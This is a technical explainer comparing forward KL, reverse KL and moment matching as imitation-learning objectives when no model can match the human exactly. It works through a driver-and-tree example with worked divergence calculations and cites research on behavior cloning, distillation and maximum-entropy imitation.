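# Forward KL, reverse KL or moment matching when an imitator cannot match the human exactly

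## Imitating a human whom no available model matches

Imitation learning trains a machine to act like a demonstrator, using records of what the demonstrator did. Engineers use it to teach robots to handle objects, and developers of language models use it when they fit a model to answers that people wrote. Because the machine learns from these records, they don't have to write rules for good behavior.

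Safety is also a reason to copy people, because a close imitator should rarely do what the person would rarely do. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe the aim as having events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. For one conservative learner, they prove a limit on how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six published arguments that a very capable imitator of humans would pose a risk of human extinction.

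A model often cannot match the human exactly, because it can produce only some kinds of behavior. Some error therefore remains however much data it is trained on, and the kind of error depends on the training objective (the quantity that training minimizes). The three objectives compared here are forward KL, reverse KL and moment matching.

### The driver and the tree

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a driver who steers around a tree, going left half the time and right the other half.

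A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability to every available action. The driver's is the human policy, p. The machine's is the imitator, q. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of situations and actions, H steps long, and the *demonstrations* are trajectories that somebody recorded while the human was acting. A policy and the workings of the world together fix how likely each trajectory is:

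P(trajectory) = P(first situation) × the product, over all H steps, of (policy's probability for the action) × (world's probability for the next situation)

Suppose the driver steers about 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees around each angle, and any angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead hits the tree. She then hits it about once in 740 attempts.

Now suppose the imitator is a policy with one preferred steering angle plus noise. It is a bell curve with the same 5-degree wobble, and training can move only its center. All such bell curves make up the *policy class*, the set of policies that the imitator's architecture and training can express. A human policy is *realizable* if it is in this class. None of these bell curves has two humps, so the human policy p is *unrealizable* (also called *misspecified*).

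Simple imitators really do have the shape of a bell curve. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a network fitted by squared error, or one that outputs a single Gaussian, ends up at the average of the actions people took. When some people pass the tree on the left and others on the right, the average action leads into the tree.

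### Why the human is usually outside the class

One reason no available model may match the human is lack of capacity. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the examples of a limited model fitted to all the text on the internet and a weak student model fitted to a powerful teacher. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes the same point about experts in general, who often use richer representations than the learner has.

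*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap between a 692-billion-parameter language model and an 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from it. The student's accuracy on competition mathematics was 5.5 percentage points lower than its teacher's. Their writing differed far more, with the frequency of the word "wait" alone differing by 29 points. This shows that a student can score nearly as well as its teacher while behaving quite differently. Part of the gap may come from the training, so another 8-billion-parameter model might come closer.

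Missing information is a separate reason an imitator may fail to match the human, and a bigger model does not help. Suppose the driver goes to whichever side of the tree is free of cyclists, but the imitator's camera does not cover the verges. Her choice then looks random in the recordings. An imitator that picks each side with equal probability matches her proportions exactly, but it turns toward the cyclist half the time. A better objective cannot easily fix this either, because, as *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes, a learner cannot evaluate a function of a context that it never observes. Missing memory is a special case. Rohatgi and colleagues mention human policies that depend on the full history when the model receives only the current situation.

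A mismatch can also arise from pooling, since data sets usually combine many people. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) traces the variety in recordings of remotely operated robots to operators with different preferences. If one driver always passes trees on the left and another always passes them on the right, their pooled record for two trees in a row contains left-left and right-right in equal shares. An imitator with no memory, even one that can express both sides at each tree, also produces left-right and right-left. These mixed routes, which neither driver ever took, make up half of what it does. The two drivers differ in habit, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats demonstrators with different goals as the more severe case.

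Richer policy classes help somewhat with the two humps. Many current robot policies draw random noise and turn it into an action through a smooth map, so nearby noise gives nearby actions. To reach both left and right, such a map must either change very steeply somewhere or send some of the noise into the space between, where the tree stands. Datres and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off. They also tested four simulated navigation tasks. In two, they found steep maps and success rates of 0.99 or better. In the other two, the maps were gentler and the success rates were 0.47 and 0.41, although the policies in those two tasks reached nearly all the routes the demonstrators used.

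Humans whose action distribution has two peaks are less common than robotics researchers tend to assume, at least in simulation. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct options per situation in five standard benchmarks and got averages between 1.0 and 1.2. They also found that plain regression remained competitive on those benchmarks. They leave open whether large collections of real robot data look the same.

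### Error that data removes and error that it does not

With 100 recorded drives, the number of left turns will typically be between 45 and 55. An imitator fitted to a sample with 45 left turns will be slightly off because the sample differs from the true proportion. This extra error from having finitely many demonstrations is called *estimation error*, and it shrinks as more drives are recorded. A million drives would give the proportion almost exactly, but the bell-curve imitator would still have only one hump. The error of the best policy in the class is called *approximation error*, and no amount of data removes it.

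Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, bound the total error of a fitted sequence model by the sum of an estimation term and an approximation term. The estimation term falls in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories and grows with the sequence length H, while the approximation term does not depend on n.

The approximation error can be large even when the chance of a mistake at each step is small. For policies that never randomize, *Learning When to Stop* measures this error by the chance that the best available policy departs from the expert's choice at any point in the trajectory. If that policy has an independent 1% chance of departing at each step, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps.

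Training can also fail to find the best policy in the class, and the resulting behavior can be much narrower than the architecture allows. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to push a T-shaped block through a half-turn, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They used a diffusion policy, which generates an action by removing noise step by step and can in principle express both directions. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch, but across ten training runs the policies still made an average of 97.6% of their attempts in one direction. The favored direction varied from run to run. Changing only how training matched noise to actions, with the same architecture, made the neglected direction much more common.

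### Measuring the distance from the human

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two probability distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It has two directions, which differ in whose behavior the average runs over:

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take only two actions, left and right. Let the human choose each with probability 0.5, and let the imitator go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Then

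KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Forward and reverse KL give the same pair of policies different scores. Over a whole trajectory, each score is a sum over steps, because the world's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The forward sum averages over situations that the human gets into, and the reverse sum over situations that the imitator gets into. For ten such trees in a row, with independent choices, the forward KL is 5.11 nats.

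Most imitation methods minimize forward KL, often implicitly. Forward KL equals the average of ln p minus the average of ln q over human behavior, and only ln q depends on the imitator. Minimizing it therefore gives the human's recorded actions as much probability as possible, which is maximum likelihood. Roboticists call this *behavior cloning*, and language-model developers call it *supervised fine-tuning*. Reverse KL is used in *on-policy distillation*, where a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given them.

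A *moment* is the average value of a chosen function of behavior, such as the steering angle or the frequency of collisions. Moment matching picks a set of such functions, the moment class F, and looks for the imitator with the smallest worst gap:

minimize over q: the largest value, over f in F, of |average of f under p − average of f under q|

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the function whose average value differs most between the learner's behavior and the human's.

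### When the human is in the class, the objectives agree

None of this would matter much if p were available. Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0,

so the divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the letters proves it for the other direction. If the class contains the human policy, minimizing either KL exactly must therefore reproduce the human's trajectories with the human's frequencies. People sometimes describe reverse KL as though it preferred to drop things. It has no such preference when p is on offer: an imitator that always goes right has a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the human policy has zero.

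With moment matching, the human policy again achieves a gap of zero, but other policies may too. If the steering angle is the only function in F, an imitator that steers straight at the tree matches the driver perfectly, because the driver's average steering angle is also straight ahead. To single out p, F must be rich enough that every other policy shows a gap on at least one of its functions. Swamy and colleagues require less of F because they care about performance. If F includes the task's true reward function, an imitator that matches every moment performs as well as the human, even if it acts differently.

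Some experimental evidence supports this argument. In the language-model study by Zhang, Gai and colleagues, the teacher was sometimes a further-trained version of the student's own starting model, so the student could certainly represent it. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation added nothing. With teachers from outside the student's model class, fine-tuning fell well short. But the two kinds of teacher also differed in other ways, and accuracy is a loose measure of likeness, so the study does not amount to a test of the argument.

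### Two kinds of leftover error

When no available model matches the human policy, every candidate has a nonzero divergence from it, and the objectives can rank the candidates differently. Ke and colleagues ask, "how should we design our objective to fail elegantly and safely?" In the tree example, they consider it reasonable for the imitator either to copy one of the driver's two routes or to cover both routes and the region between them.

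The invented steering angles show what each answer costs.

| Policy | Passes left | Hits the tree | Passes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 49.9% | 0.13% | 49.9% |
| Imitator centered straight ahead | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| Imitator centered 20 degrees right | under 0.001% | 0.13% | 99.9% |

The imitator centered straight ahead hits the tree about 500 times as often as the driver does. This is *added behavior*, meaning acts that the imitator is far more likely to take than the human is. The imitator still passes the tree on each side fairly often, so it keeps both of the driver's routes.

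The imitator centered on the right shows *dropped behavior*, actions that the human sometimes takes and the imitator almost never does. Ke and colleagues prefer this outcome for many tasks because, they argue, one good way past the tree is enough. That reason is sound if the goal is to get past the tree, but if the goal is to stay close to what drivers do, half of their behavior is missing, and counting collisions would never show this.

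## What forward and reverse KL each penalize

In the tree example, forward KL is lower for the imitator that steers straight at the tree, and reverse KL is lower for the one that always passes on the right. The usual reference for this difference is Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), a technical report on approximating a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. Minka wrote about Bayesian computation, but his account applies to any two distributions, including a human's policy and an imitator's.

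### A small penalty for one error and an infinite one for the other

Suppose the imitator spends a share m of its probability on acts the human never takes. Within the acts that the human does take, let q₀ be the imitator's behavior, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. The imitator's probability for each of those acts is then (1 − m) q₀, and

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln [p / ((1 − m) q₀)] = KL(p‖q₀) − ln(1 − m)

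Since KL(p‖q₀) is never negative, the forward KL is at least −ln(1 − m). It equals that minimum when the imitator takes the human's acts in the same proportions as the human does. The new acts contribute nothing to the sum, because p is zero for each of them. They raise forward KL only by taking probability away from the human's acts.

If m is 5%, the minimum forward KL is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. Reverse KL is infinite for the same imitator, because it averages ln(q/p) over the imitator's acts, and p is zero for 5% of them.

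Now suppose the imitator adds nothing new but never takes certain acts that make up a share m of human behavior. Rescale the rest of the human's behavior in the same way and call it p₀. The same steps give

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p₀) − ln(1 − m)

so reverse KL can be as low as 0.051 nats when 5% of human behavior has disappeared. Forward KL is infinite this time, because the human sometimes does things to which the imitator gives no probability.

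| Imitator's only error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of its acts are ones the human never takes | 0.051 nats | infinite |
| It never takes acts that make up 5% of human behavior | infinite | 0.051 nats |

Minka, following Frey and colleagues, calls forward KL *inclusive* and reverse KL *exclusive*. Minimizing an inclusive divergence avoids false negatives, which in imitation are human behaviors that the imitator drops, while minimizing an exclusive one avoids false positives, which are behaviors that the imitator adds.

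The infinities can produce strange rankings. Suppose an imitator spends 99% of its time doing things the human never does and copies the human's proportions in the remaining 1%. Its forward KL is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. An imitator that matches the human almost perfectly, but never does one thing the human does once in a million times, gets a worse score of infinity. Reverse KL has a similar flaw. It gives 4.6 nats to an imitator that drops 99% of the human's behavior and keeps the rest in proportion, but infinity to one that matches the human except for doing something new once in a million times.

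In practice the penalties are usually finite, because most imitators, including language models, and most people give every action at least a tiny probability. Suppose an imitator takes some act 5% of the time, the human takes it once in a million times, and both choose among all other acts in the same proportions. The reverse KL is then about 0.49 nats. If the human takes the act only once in a billion times, it is 0.84 nats. The forward KL is 0.051 nats in both cases. Reverse KL therefore increases as the act becomes rarer for the human, but only logarithmically, so making the act a thousand times rarer adds about a third of a nat.

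### One bell curve for a driver with two routes

Most unrealizable cases involve both kinds of error at once, and a continuous example shows how each divergence trades them off. Each pass is a single number, the distance in meters from the middle of the tree to the middle of the car, negative to the left. A careful driver passes on the left half the time and on the right the other half, averaging 3 meters on each side with a standard deviation of half a meter. The car hits the tree if their middles come within 1 meter of each other, which happens to her about once in 32,000 passes. The imitator is a single bell curve, and training can now change its width as well as its center.

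Minimizing forward KL means minimizing the average of −ln q over the driver's passes. For a bell curve with center μ and variance v, that average is

½ ln(2πv) + (9.25 + μ²) / (2v)

where 9.25 is the average of her squared distance from the tree, 3² + 0.5². The expression is smallest at μ = 0 and v = 9.25, a standard deviation of 3.04 meters. As Minka explains, the best bell curve under forward KL always has the mean and variance of the distribution it approximates, so in this policy class forward KL amounts to matching two moments. About 26% of the resulting curve lies within 1 meter of the tree. This imitator crashes some 8,000 times as often as the driver.

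Reverse KL is smallest for a curve centered on one of her two routes, at 3 or −3 meters, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.5.

| Imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hits the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center 0, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.11 nats | 5.76 nats | 26% |
| Center 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 35.3 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.003% |

The reverse KL of 0.69 is ln 2, which is −ln(1 − m) for an imitator that drops half of what the driver does. The forward KL of 35.3 is finite only because a bell curve never reaches zero. The driver's left-hand route is 12 standard deviations from the center of an imitator that keeps right, so each pass she makes there adds a penalty of about 72 nats. Half her passes are on the left, so the average penalty is 36 nats, and subtracting ln 2 gives 35.3. The wide curve's reverse KL of 5.76 comes from the places it goes and she doesn't, both near the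 tree and far beyond her usual routes.

*Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) uses nearly the same example, with humps at −3 and 3 that are one-fifth as wide, to illustrate how minimizing reverse KL fits only one of them.

Reverse KL has more than one local minimum here, so where the imitator ends up can also depend on where its training starts. If training starts from the wide forward-KL curve and follows reverse KL downhill, the curve narrows to a standard deviation of about 2.5 meters and stays centered on the tree. Reverse KL is 5.1 nats there, and any small change increases it. This minimum is only about 0.03 nats deep, though, so the noise of ordinary training would probably push the imitator out of it and toward one side. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the forward-KL solution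 to such a problem as typically a local maximum or saddle point of reverse KL, which isn't quite right for this driver.

The wide curve is the better imitation for some purposes. Minka generated 210 random mixtures of two bell curves, fitted a single bell curve to each, and checked how well it preserved the probability of a positive value. Forward KL gave the smallest average error of the divergences he tried. The exclusive divergences did poorly because they tended to put all the probability on one side of zero. Similarly, the wide curve is left of the tree's center half the time, as the driver is, while the narrow curve is never there. Forward KL is therefore the better choice for estimating how often she goes left, but not for controlling a car with someone in it.

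### Which behavior survives under reverse KL

The driver's two routes are equally common, so it is a matter of chance which one a reverse-KL imitator takes. For routes that are not equally common, *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, derives an exact rule that holds when the routes don't overlap. If the human takes route j with probability w and behaves as p_j when she does, then an imitator confined to that route has

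KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_j) − ln w

The last term is 0.11 nats for a route she takes 90% of the time and 2.30 nats for one she takes 10% of the time. If the imitator can fit every route equally well, it keeps the most common one. The other routes affect the score only through w, so the score is the same whether the missing 10% is one route or fifty, and whether or not anyone's safety depends on it.

If the imitator fits one route better than another, minimizing reverse KL can put it on the less common one. Suppose the driver goes left 60% of the time, about 6 meters out with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters, and right 40% of the time, 3 meters out with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the imitator's standard deviation is fixed at 0.5. On the left, its reverse KL is 0.65 nats for the poor fit plus 0.51 for the route's 60% weight, or 1.16 nats. On the right, the fit is perfect and the 40% weight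 adds 0.92 nats, so minimizing reverse KL selects the right-hand route, which she takes less often.

An imitator with an adjustable width would go left here. Minka found that when a bell curve's width can vary, the best fit under a strongly exclusive divergence covers the hump with the largest total probability, even if another hump has a higher peak. So what a reverse-KL imitator retains depends on both what people do most and what the policy class can express well.

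### What each direction counts after the first mistake

Most imitators act many times in a row, and one action affects which situations come next. Written out step by step, the two divergences between trajectories follow two chain rules:

KL(p‖q) = Σ over steps h of E_p [ KL(p(·|s_h) ‖ q(·|s_h)) ]

KL(q‖p) = Σ over steps h of E_q [ KL(q(·|s_h) ‖ p(·|s_h)) ]

Here s_h is the situation at step h, E_p is an average over what happens when the human acts, and E_q is an average over what happens when the imitator acts. Both rules are exact; Xu and colleagues use the forward rule, and Ke and colleagues prove the reverse one.

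The difference between E_p and E_q matters most once the imitator has made a mistake. In a two-step drive, for example, suppose the human leaves the road at the first step once in 10,000 drives, and the imitator once in 100. At the second step, a human on the verge steers back 99% of the time and keeps going 1% of the time, while the imitator steers back 1% of the time and keeps going 99%. If they are still on the road, the two behave identically.

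| | From leaving the road | From behavior on the verge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0095 nats | 0.0005 nats | 0.0099 nats |
| Reverse KL | 0.036 nats | 0.045 nats | 0.081 nats |

The human's and the imitator's behavior on the verge differs by 4.5 nats in either direction. Forward KL multiplies this difference by the human's chance of being on the verge, 1 in 10,000, so it makes up about 5% of the total. Reverse KL multiplies it by the imitator's chance, 1 in 100, so it makes up more than half.

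If the human never leaves the road, forward KL doesn't depend on what the imitator does after leaving it. An imitator that has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each of 100 steps, and otherwise matches the human, has a forward KL of 100 × −ln 0.99, or 1.005 nats, whether it then steers gently back or drives into a wall. This is again −ln(1 − m), where m is now the 63% chance that the imitator leaves the road at some point. So on a long task, an imitator can have a forward KL of about one nat even if most of its trajectories go somewhere the human never goes.

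Reverse KL can distinguish a good recovery from a bad one only if the human sometimes has to recover too. If the human never leaves the road, both imitators have infinite reverse KL. Recordings alone are also not enough to measure it. Ke and colleagues point out that minimizing reverse KL directly requires an expert to consult about any situation the imitator reaches.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) applies forward KL in the situations the imitator itself reaches. The imitator acts, a person says what she would have done in each of those situations, and her answers join the training data. This gives the imitator practice at recovering from mistakes, but it can also reward the imitator for making them. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who always stays on the track and a learner that can copy her perfectly off the track but not on it. If the learner leaves the track at the first step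 with 99% probability, it incurs a penalty of about 4.6 nats once and almost none afterward, because off the track it does exactly what she would do. A learner that stays on the track but takes every corner a little differently, at 0.1 nats per step, accumulates 10 nats over 100 steps, so it scores worse. Reverse KL avoids this problem because leaving the track would make it infinite.

### Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL

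In the forward KL between trajectories, training can change only the probabilities that the imitator gives to the human's actions. Minimizing it is therefore the same as

minimize over q: −E_p [ Σ over steps h of ln q(a_h | s_h) ]

where a_h is the action the human took at step h. Nobody can average over everything the human might do, so developers use the recorded trajectories instead, and the result is behavior cloning. Training needs only pairs of situations and actions. It does not need a simulator, the human's probabilities or any trial runs by the imitator.

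Least-squares regression is a special case. If the imitator's action is a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ around a predicted action f(s), then

−ln q(a|s) = (a − f(s))² / (2σ²) + constant

so a network trained on squared error is also minimizing forward KL, within a policy class that has one hump of fixed width. For language models, Xu and colleagues state the corresponding equivalence between next-token training and forward KL over whole sequences. It does not require the true policy to be in the class.

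Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe several imitation methods as minimizing a divergence from the expert. One of them, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), minimizes a reverse KL. AIRL has only recordings of the human, so it cannot compute ln(q/p) directly. Instead, it trains a classifier to tell the human's situation–action pairs from the imitator's. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain why this works. With equal numbers of human and imitator pairs, the log-odds that the best classifier assigns to a pair equal the logarithm of the ratio between that pair's frequencies in the two groups.

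The reverse KL in AIRL compares how often each situation–action pair occurs, but not how the pairs join up into trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove that a divergence between these average frequencies is never larger than the divergence between trajectories. It can be much smaller, as an example adapted from Minka shows. A quarter of drivers pass two trees in a row on the left, and three quarters pass both on the right. The imitator again has no memory.

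The best such imitator under forward KL goes left at each tree a quarter of the time. In 37.5% of its drives it weaves between the trees, left then right or right then left, which no driver does. It also passes both on the right nine times as often as both on the left, while the true ratio is three to one. Its forward KL is 0.56 nats, and its reverse KL over trajectories is infinite. The only imitators with finite reverse KL are the one that always goes right, at 0.29 nats, and the one that always goes left, at 1.39 nats.

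But the weaving imitator goes left at each tree exactly as often as the drivers do. If the situation records only which tree is ahead, the average frequencies are identical and the KL between them is zero in both directions. A method that minimizes reverse KL between frequencies could therefore produce an imitator that reverse KL between trajectories rules out.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed two reasons why methods like AIRL often outperform behavior cloning when demonstrations are few: these methods also match the situations the expert gets into, and their divergences are mode-seeking. After experiments in simulated control tasks, they concluded that matching the situations contributed most.

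### How far "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" hold

Researchers usually call forward KL *mass-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*. A mass-covering imitator gives probability to everything the human does, and to much that lies between those behaviors. A mode-seeking imitator concentrates on some of the human's behavior and drops the rest. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits both labels to Minka and warns that a forward-KL student may become too diffuse if it has limited capacity. The mode-seeking description of reverse KL also assumes limited capacity.

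Even in a restricted class, minimizing forward KL does not always produce an imitator that covers what the human does. If the imitator's standard deviation in the two-route example is fixed at 0.5 meters, the same as the driver's on each route, forward KL is lowest, at 17.3 nats, when the curve is centered on the tree. The driver stays at least 2 meters from the tree in 98% of her passes, but the imitator does so in only 0.006%. It crashes 95% of the time, while she almost never does. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls forward KL with single-humped policies "mean-seeking", which is more accurate here.

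The infinite penalty for dropped behavior leads a model to add behavior only when the model's flexibility is limited. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model must cover every sequence in its training data and that this forces it to fill the gaps with sequences nobody wrote. But a flexible enough model would give all its probability to the training sequences, since this makes its forward KL from the data zero. A less flexible model fills the gaps because it cannot raise the probability of one sequence without also raising that of similar ones. Developers often want this, because a model that only recited its training data would be of little use.

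Covering also applies only to the training target, which may not include all the abilities a model already has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL, with reinforcement learning that penalizes departures from the starting model, which minimizes a reverse KL. The reinforcement learning doesn't imitate a human, because its target is the starting model's own behavior reweighted by reward. The book argues that supervised fine-tuning makes the model forget more of what it could do before, even though forward KL is mass-covering. In its account, stretching the model to cover a new target pulls probability away from its old behavior, while reverse KL can shift part of the model toward the target and leave the rest unchanged.

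Reverse KL loses its mode-seeking tendency when the teacher's choices are nearly uniform, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). In that limit, it becomes equivalent to forward KL, and a limited student ends up more random than its teacher. This effect may be rare in practice, since reverse KL did not increase randomness on average in the paper's experiments with large language models.

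As the policy class grows, forward and reverse KL lead to increasingly similar policies. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that they agree when the student can match its teacher. The proof relies on reverse KL being strictly convex in q, so that it has only one minimum if q can be any distribution. This argument fails for a restricted class because mixtures of its members may fall outside it. An equal mixture of two bell curves is not a bell curve, so in the two-route example the class contains no path of steadily improving mixtures from one route to the other. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) accepts the equivalence in theory but notes that it assumes a capable enough student and perfect optimization, which are rare when a small model learns from a large one.

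The objectives can nearly agree without a perfect match. Write the imitator's probability for each act as q = p(1 + δ). If δ is small for every act, then

KL(p‖q) ≈ KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Σ p δ²

If a human goes left half the time and an imitator goes left 55% of the time, forward and reverse KL are both 0.0050 nats. They differ much more for the imitator that goes left 90% of the time. When the best available policies are close to the human's, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters.

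Forward and reverse KL can agree on an unsafe imitator. Suppose training can adjust the centers and weights of the imitator's two humps, but each standard deviation is fixed at 0.7 meters instead of the driver's 0.5. Both objectives then select nearly the same imitator, with equally weighted humps, one on each of her routes. Its forward KL is 0.09 nats and its reverse KL is 0.14 nats, but it hits the tree in 0.21% of its passes, nearly 70 times as often as she does. Crashes barely affect either KL because each is an average over passes, and both the driver and the imitator rarely crash.

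More expressive policies may therefore reduce the difference between the two objectives without removing it. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) takes this view of diffusion models and flow models, a related kind of generator, and adds that the choice of objective may still affect performance in practice.

Minka similarly writes that if the approximating family fits well, the choice of divergence makes little difference, and one may as well use whichever takes the least computation. If it fits poorly, he considers an exclusive divergence "safest" because it models only one hump, whereas his message-passing algorithm would probably fail to converge with an inclusive one. Behavior cloning doesn't have this convergence problem, even when its solution runs into the tree, so his advice doesn't settle which error is safer in an imitator.

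## What moment matching fixes and what it leaves free

Both KL divergences compare the imitator with the human using the ratio between their probabilities for each act. Moment matching compares only the averages of chosen functions of behavior, such as the car's distance from the tree or an indicator that equals 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise.

### An adversary that looks for the largest gap

In the game that Swamy and colleagues describe, the imitator's opponent is an adversary, in practice a second optimizer. Its best score is the largest gap on any function f in the moment class F, and training adjusts the imitator to shrink that gap:

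d_F(p, q) = max over f in F of |E_p f − E_q f|

Statisticians call a distance of this form an *integral probability metric*. KL belongs to another family, the f-divergences, which average a fixed convex function φ of the probability ratio:

D_φ(p‖q) = Σ q(a) φ(p(a)/q(a))

Setting φ(t) = t ln t gives forward KL, and φ(t) = −ln t gives reverse KL. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that, trivial cases aside, φ-divergences and integral probability metrics share only one member, the *total variation distance*. Its moment class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and the largest gap is Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which many authors halve. If the human goes left half the time and the imitator 90% of the time, the distance is 0.8, and the adversary's best function is 1 for right and −1 for left.

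Total variation distance uses the richest class of moments with given bounds, so an imitator at distance zero has exactly the human's probabilities. With finitely many recordings, such a rich class also captures chance patterns in the sample. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a task in which matching the recorded averages can lead the learner to take an action the expert never takes.

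The two families differ most when human and imitator never do exactly the same thing. Suppose a driver always passes exactly 3 meters to the right of the tree's middle. One imitator always passes at 3.1 meters, and another always drives into the middle of the tree. KL is infinite in both directions for both imitators. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per meter, the gap is the *Wasserstein distance*, which is 0.1 for the first imitator and 3 for the second.

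Forward KL can also be written as a game, with a penalty on the adversary. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, arrange a standard formula for it as

KL(p‖q) = max over bounded g of { E_p g − E_q g − ln E_q exp(g − E_q g) }

The adversary may pick any bounded function here, but is penalized if the function varies a lot under the imitator. In the left–right example the best choice is g = ln(p/q). The gap between its averages under the human and the imitator is 0.879, the penalty is 0.368, and the difference is the forward KL of 0.511 nats. An integral probability metric has no such penalty, so the adversary is limited only by which functions F contains.

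### Which averages identify the driver

Three imitators match some of the averages of the careful driver, who passes about 3 meters to the left or right of the tree's middle.

| Policy | Mean position | Variance | Within 1 meter of the tree's middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0 | 9.25 | 0.003% |
| Always straight at the tree | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Bell curve with standard deviation 3.04 | 0 | 9.25 | 26% |
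| 3.04 meters left or right, with equal probability | 0 | 9.25 | 0% |

If position is the only function in F, the imitator that always hits the tree has a gap of zero. Adding squared position rules it out, but the other two imitators still match the human exactly on both functions. One is the bell curve, the forward-KL solution, which crashes in a quarter of its passes. The other is the two-position imitator, which never crashes. Adding a third function, the indicator for being within 1 meter of the tree's middle, separates them. The bell curve then has a gap of 26 percentage points, and the two-position imitator has a gap of 0.003.

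The two-position imitator still differs from the driver, because she varies her distance from the tree and it doesn't. The average fourth power of her position is 94.7, against 85.6 for the imitator, so adding that as a fourth test would tell them apart. But stranger imitators also pass the first three tests. One drives by 2.18 meters to the left or right of the tree in 99.5% of its drives, and 30 meters out in the other 0.5%, regardless of what is there. Its mean and variance equal hers, and it never hits the tree.

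A perfect match guarantees that the imitator and the human have equal averages for every function in F, and therefore for weighted sums of those functions, but their averages for any other function may differ.

### Forward KL is sometimes moment matching

An *exponential family* is a policy class of the form

q_θ(a) = exp(θ·f(a)) / Z(θ)

where f(a) is a list of functions, θ is a list of adjustable weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The forward KL to such a policy is

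KL(p‖q_θ) = E_p ln p − θ·E_p f + ln Z(θ)

Differentiating ln Z(θ) gives the imitator's own average of f, so the gradient of the forward KL is

E_q f − E_p f

The gradient of forward KL is zero exactly when the imitator's average of f matches the human's. Because ln Z(θ) is convex, any such point is a minimum, so minimizing forward KL over the exponential family defined by f is the same as matching the moments f. Bell curves with adjustable center and width are the exponential family for f(a) = (a, a²), which is why the forward-KL solution for the driver has her mean and variance.

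So the three objectives overlap, and behavior cloning can be a form of moment matching with a small moment class. Most neural-network policies don't form an exponential family, but a weaker result holds for any smooth class. At a forward-KL minimum away from the edge of the class, the derivatives of ln q with respect to the weights average zero under the human. They always average zero under the imitator, so the imitator matches the human's averages for these functions of behavior. But the functions come from the architecture and the trained weights, and nobody chose them to detect crashes.

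### Maximum-entropy imitation

When several policies match the human's moments equally well, moment matching needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the most random behavior that still has the human's averages. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of −ln q under q.

This rule leads back to the exponential family. Let q be the member of the family that matches the human's averages, and let r be any other distribution that matches them too. Then

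entropy(r) = −E_r ln q − KL(r‖q) = entropy(q) − KL(r‖q)

The second step works because ln q depends on behavior only through f, whose averages are the same under r and q. KL is never negative, so r cannot have higher entropy than q. Maximum-entropy imitation with the functions f therefore has the same solution as maximum likelihood over the exponential family built from f.

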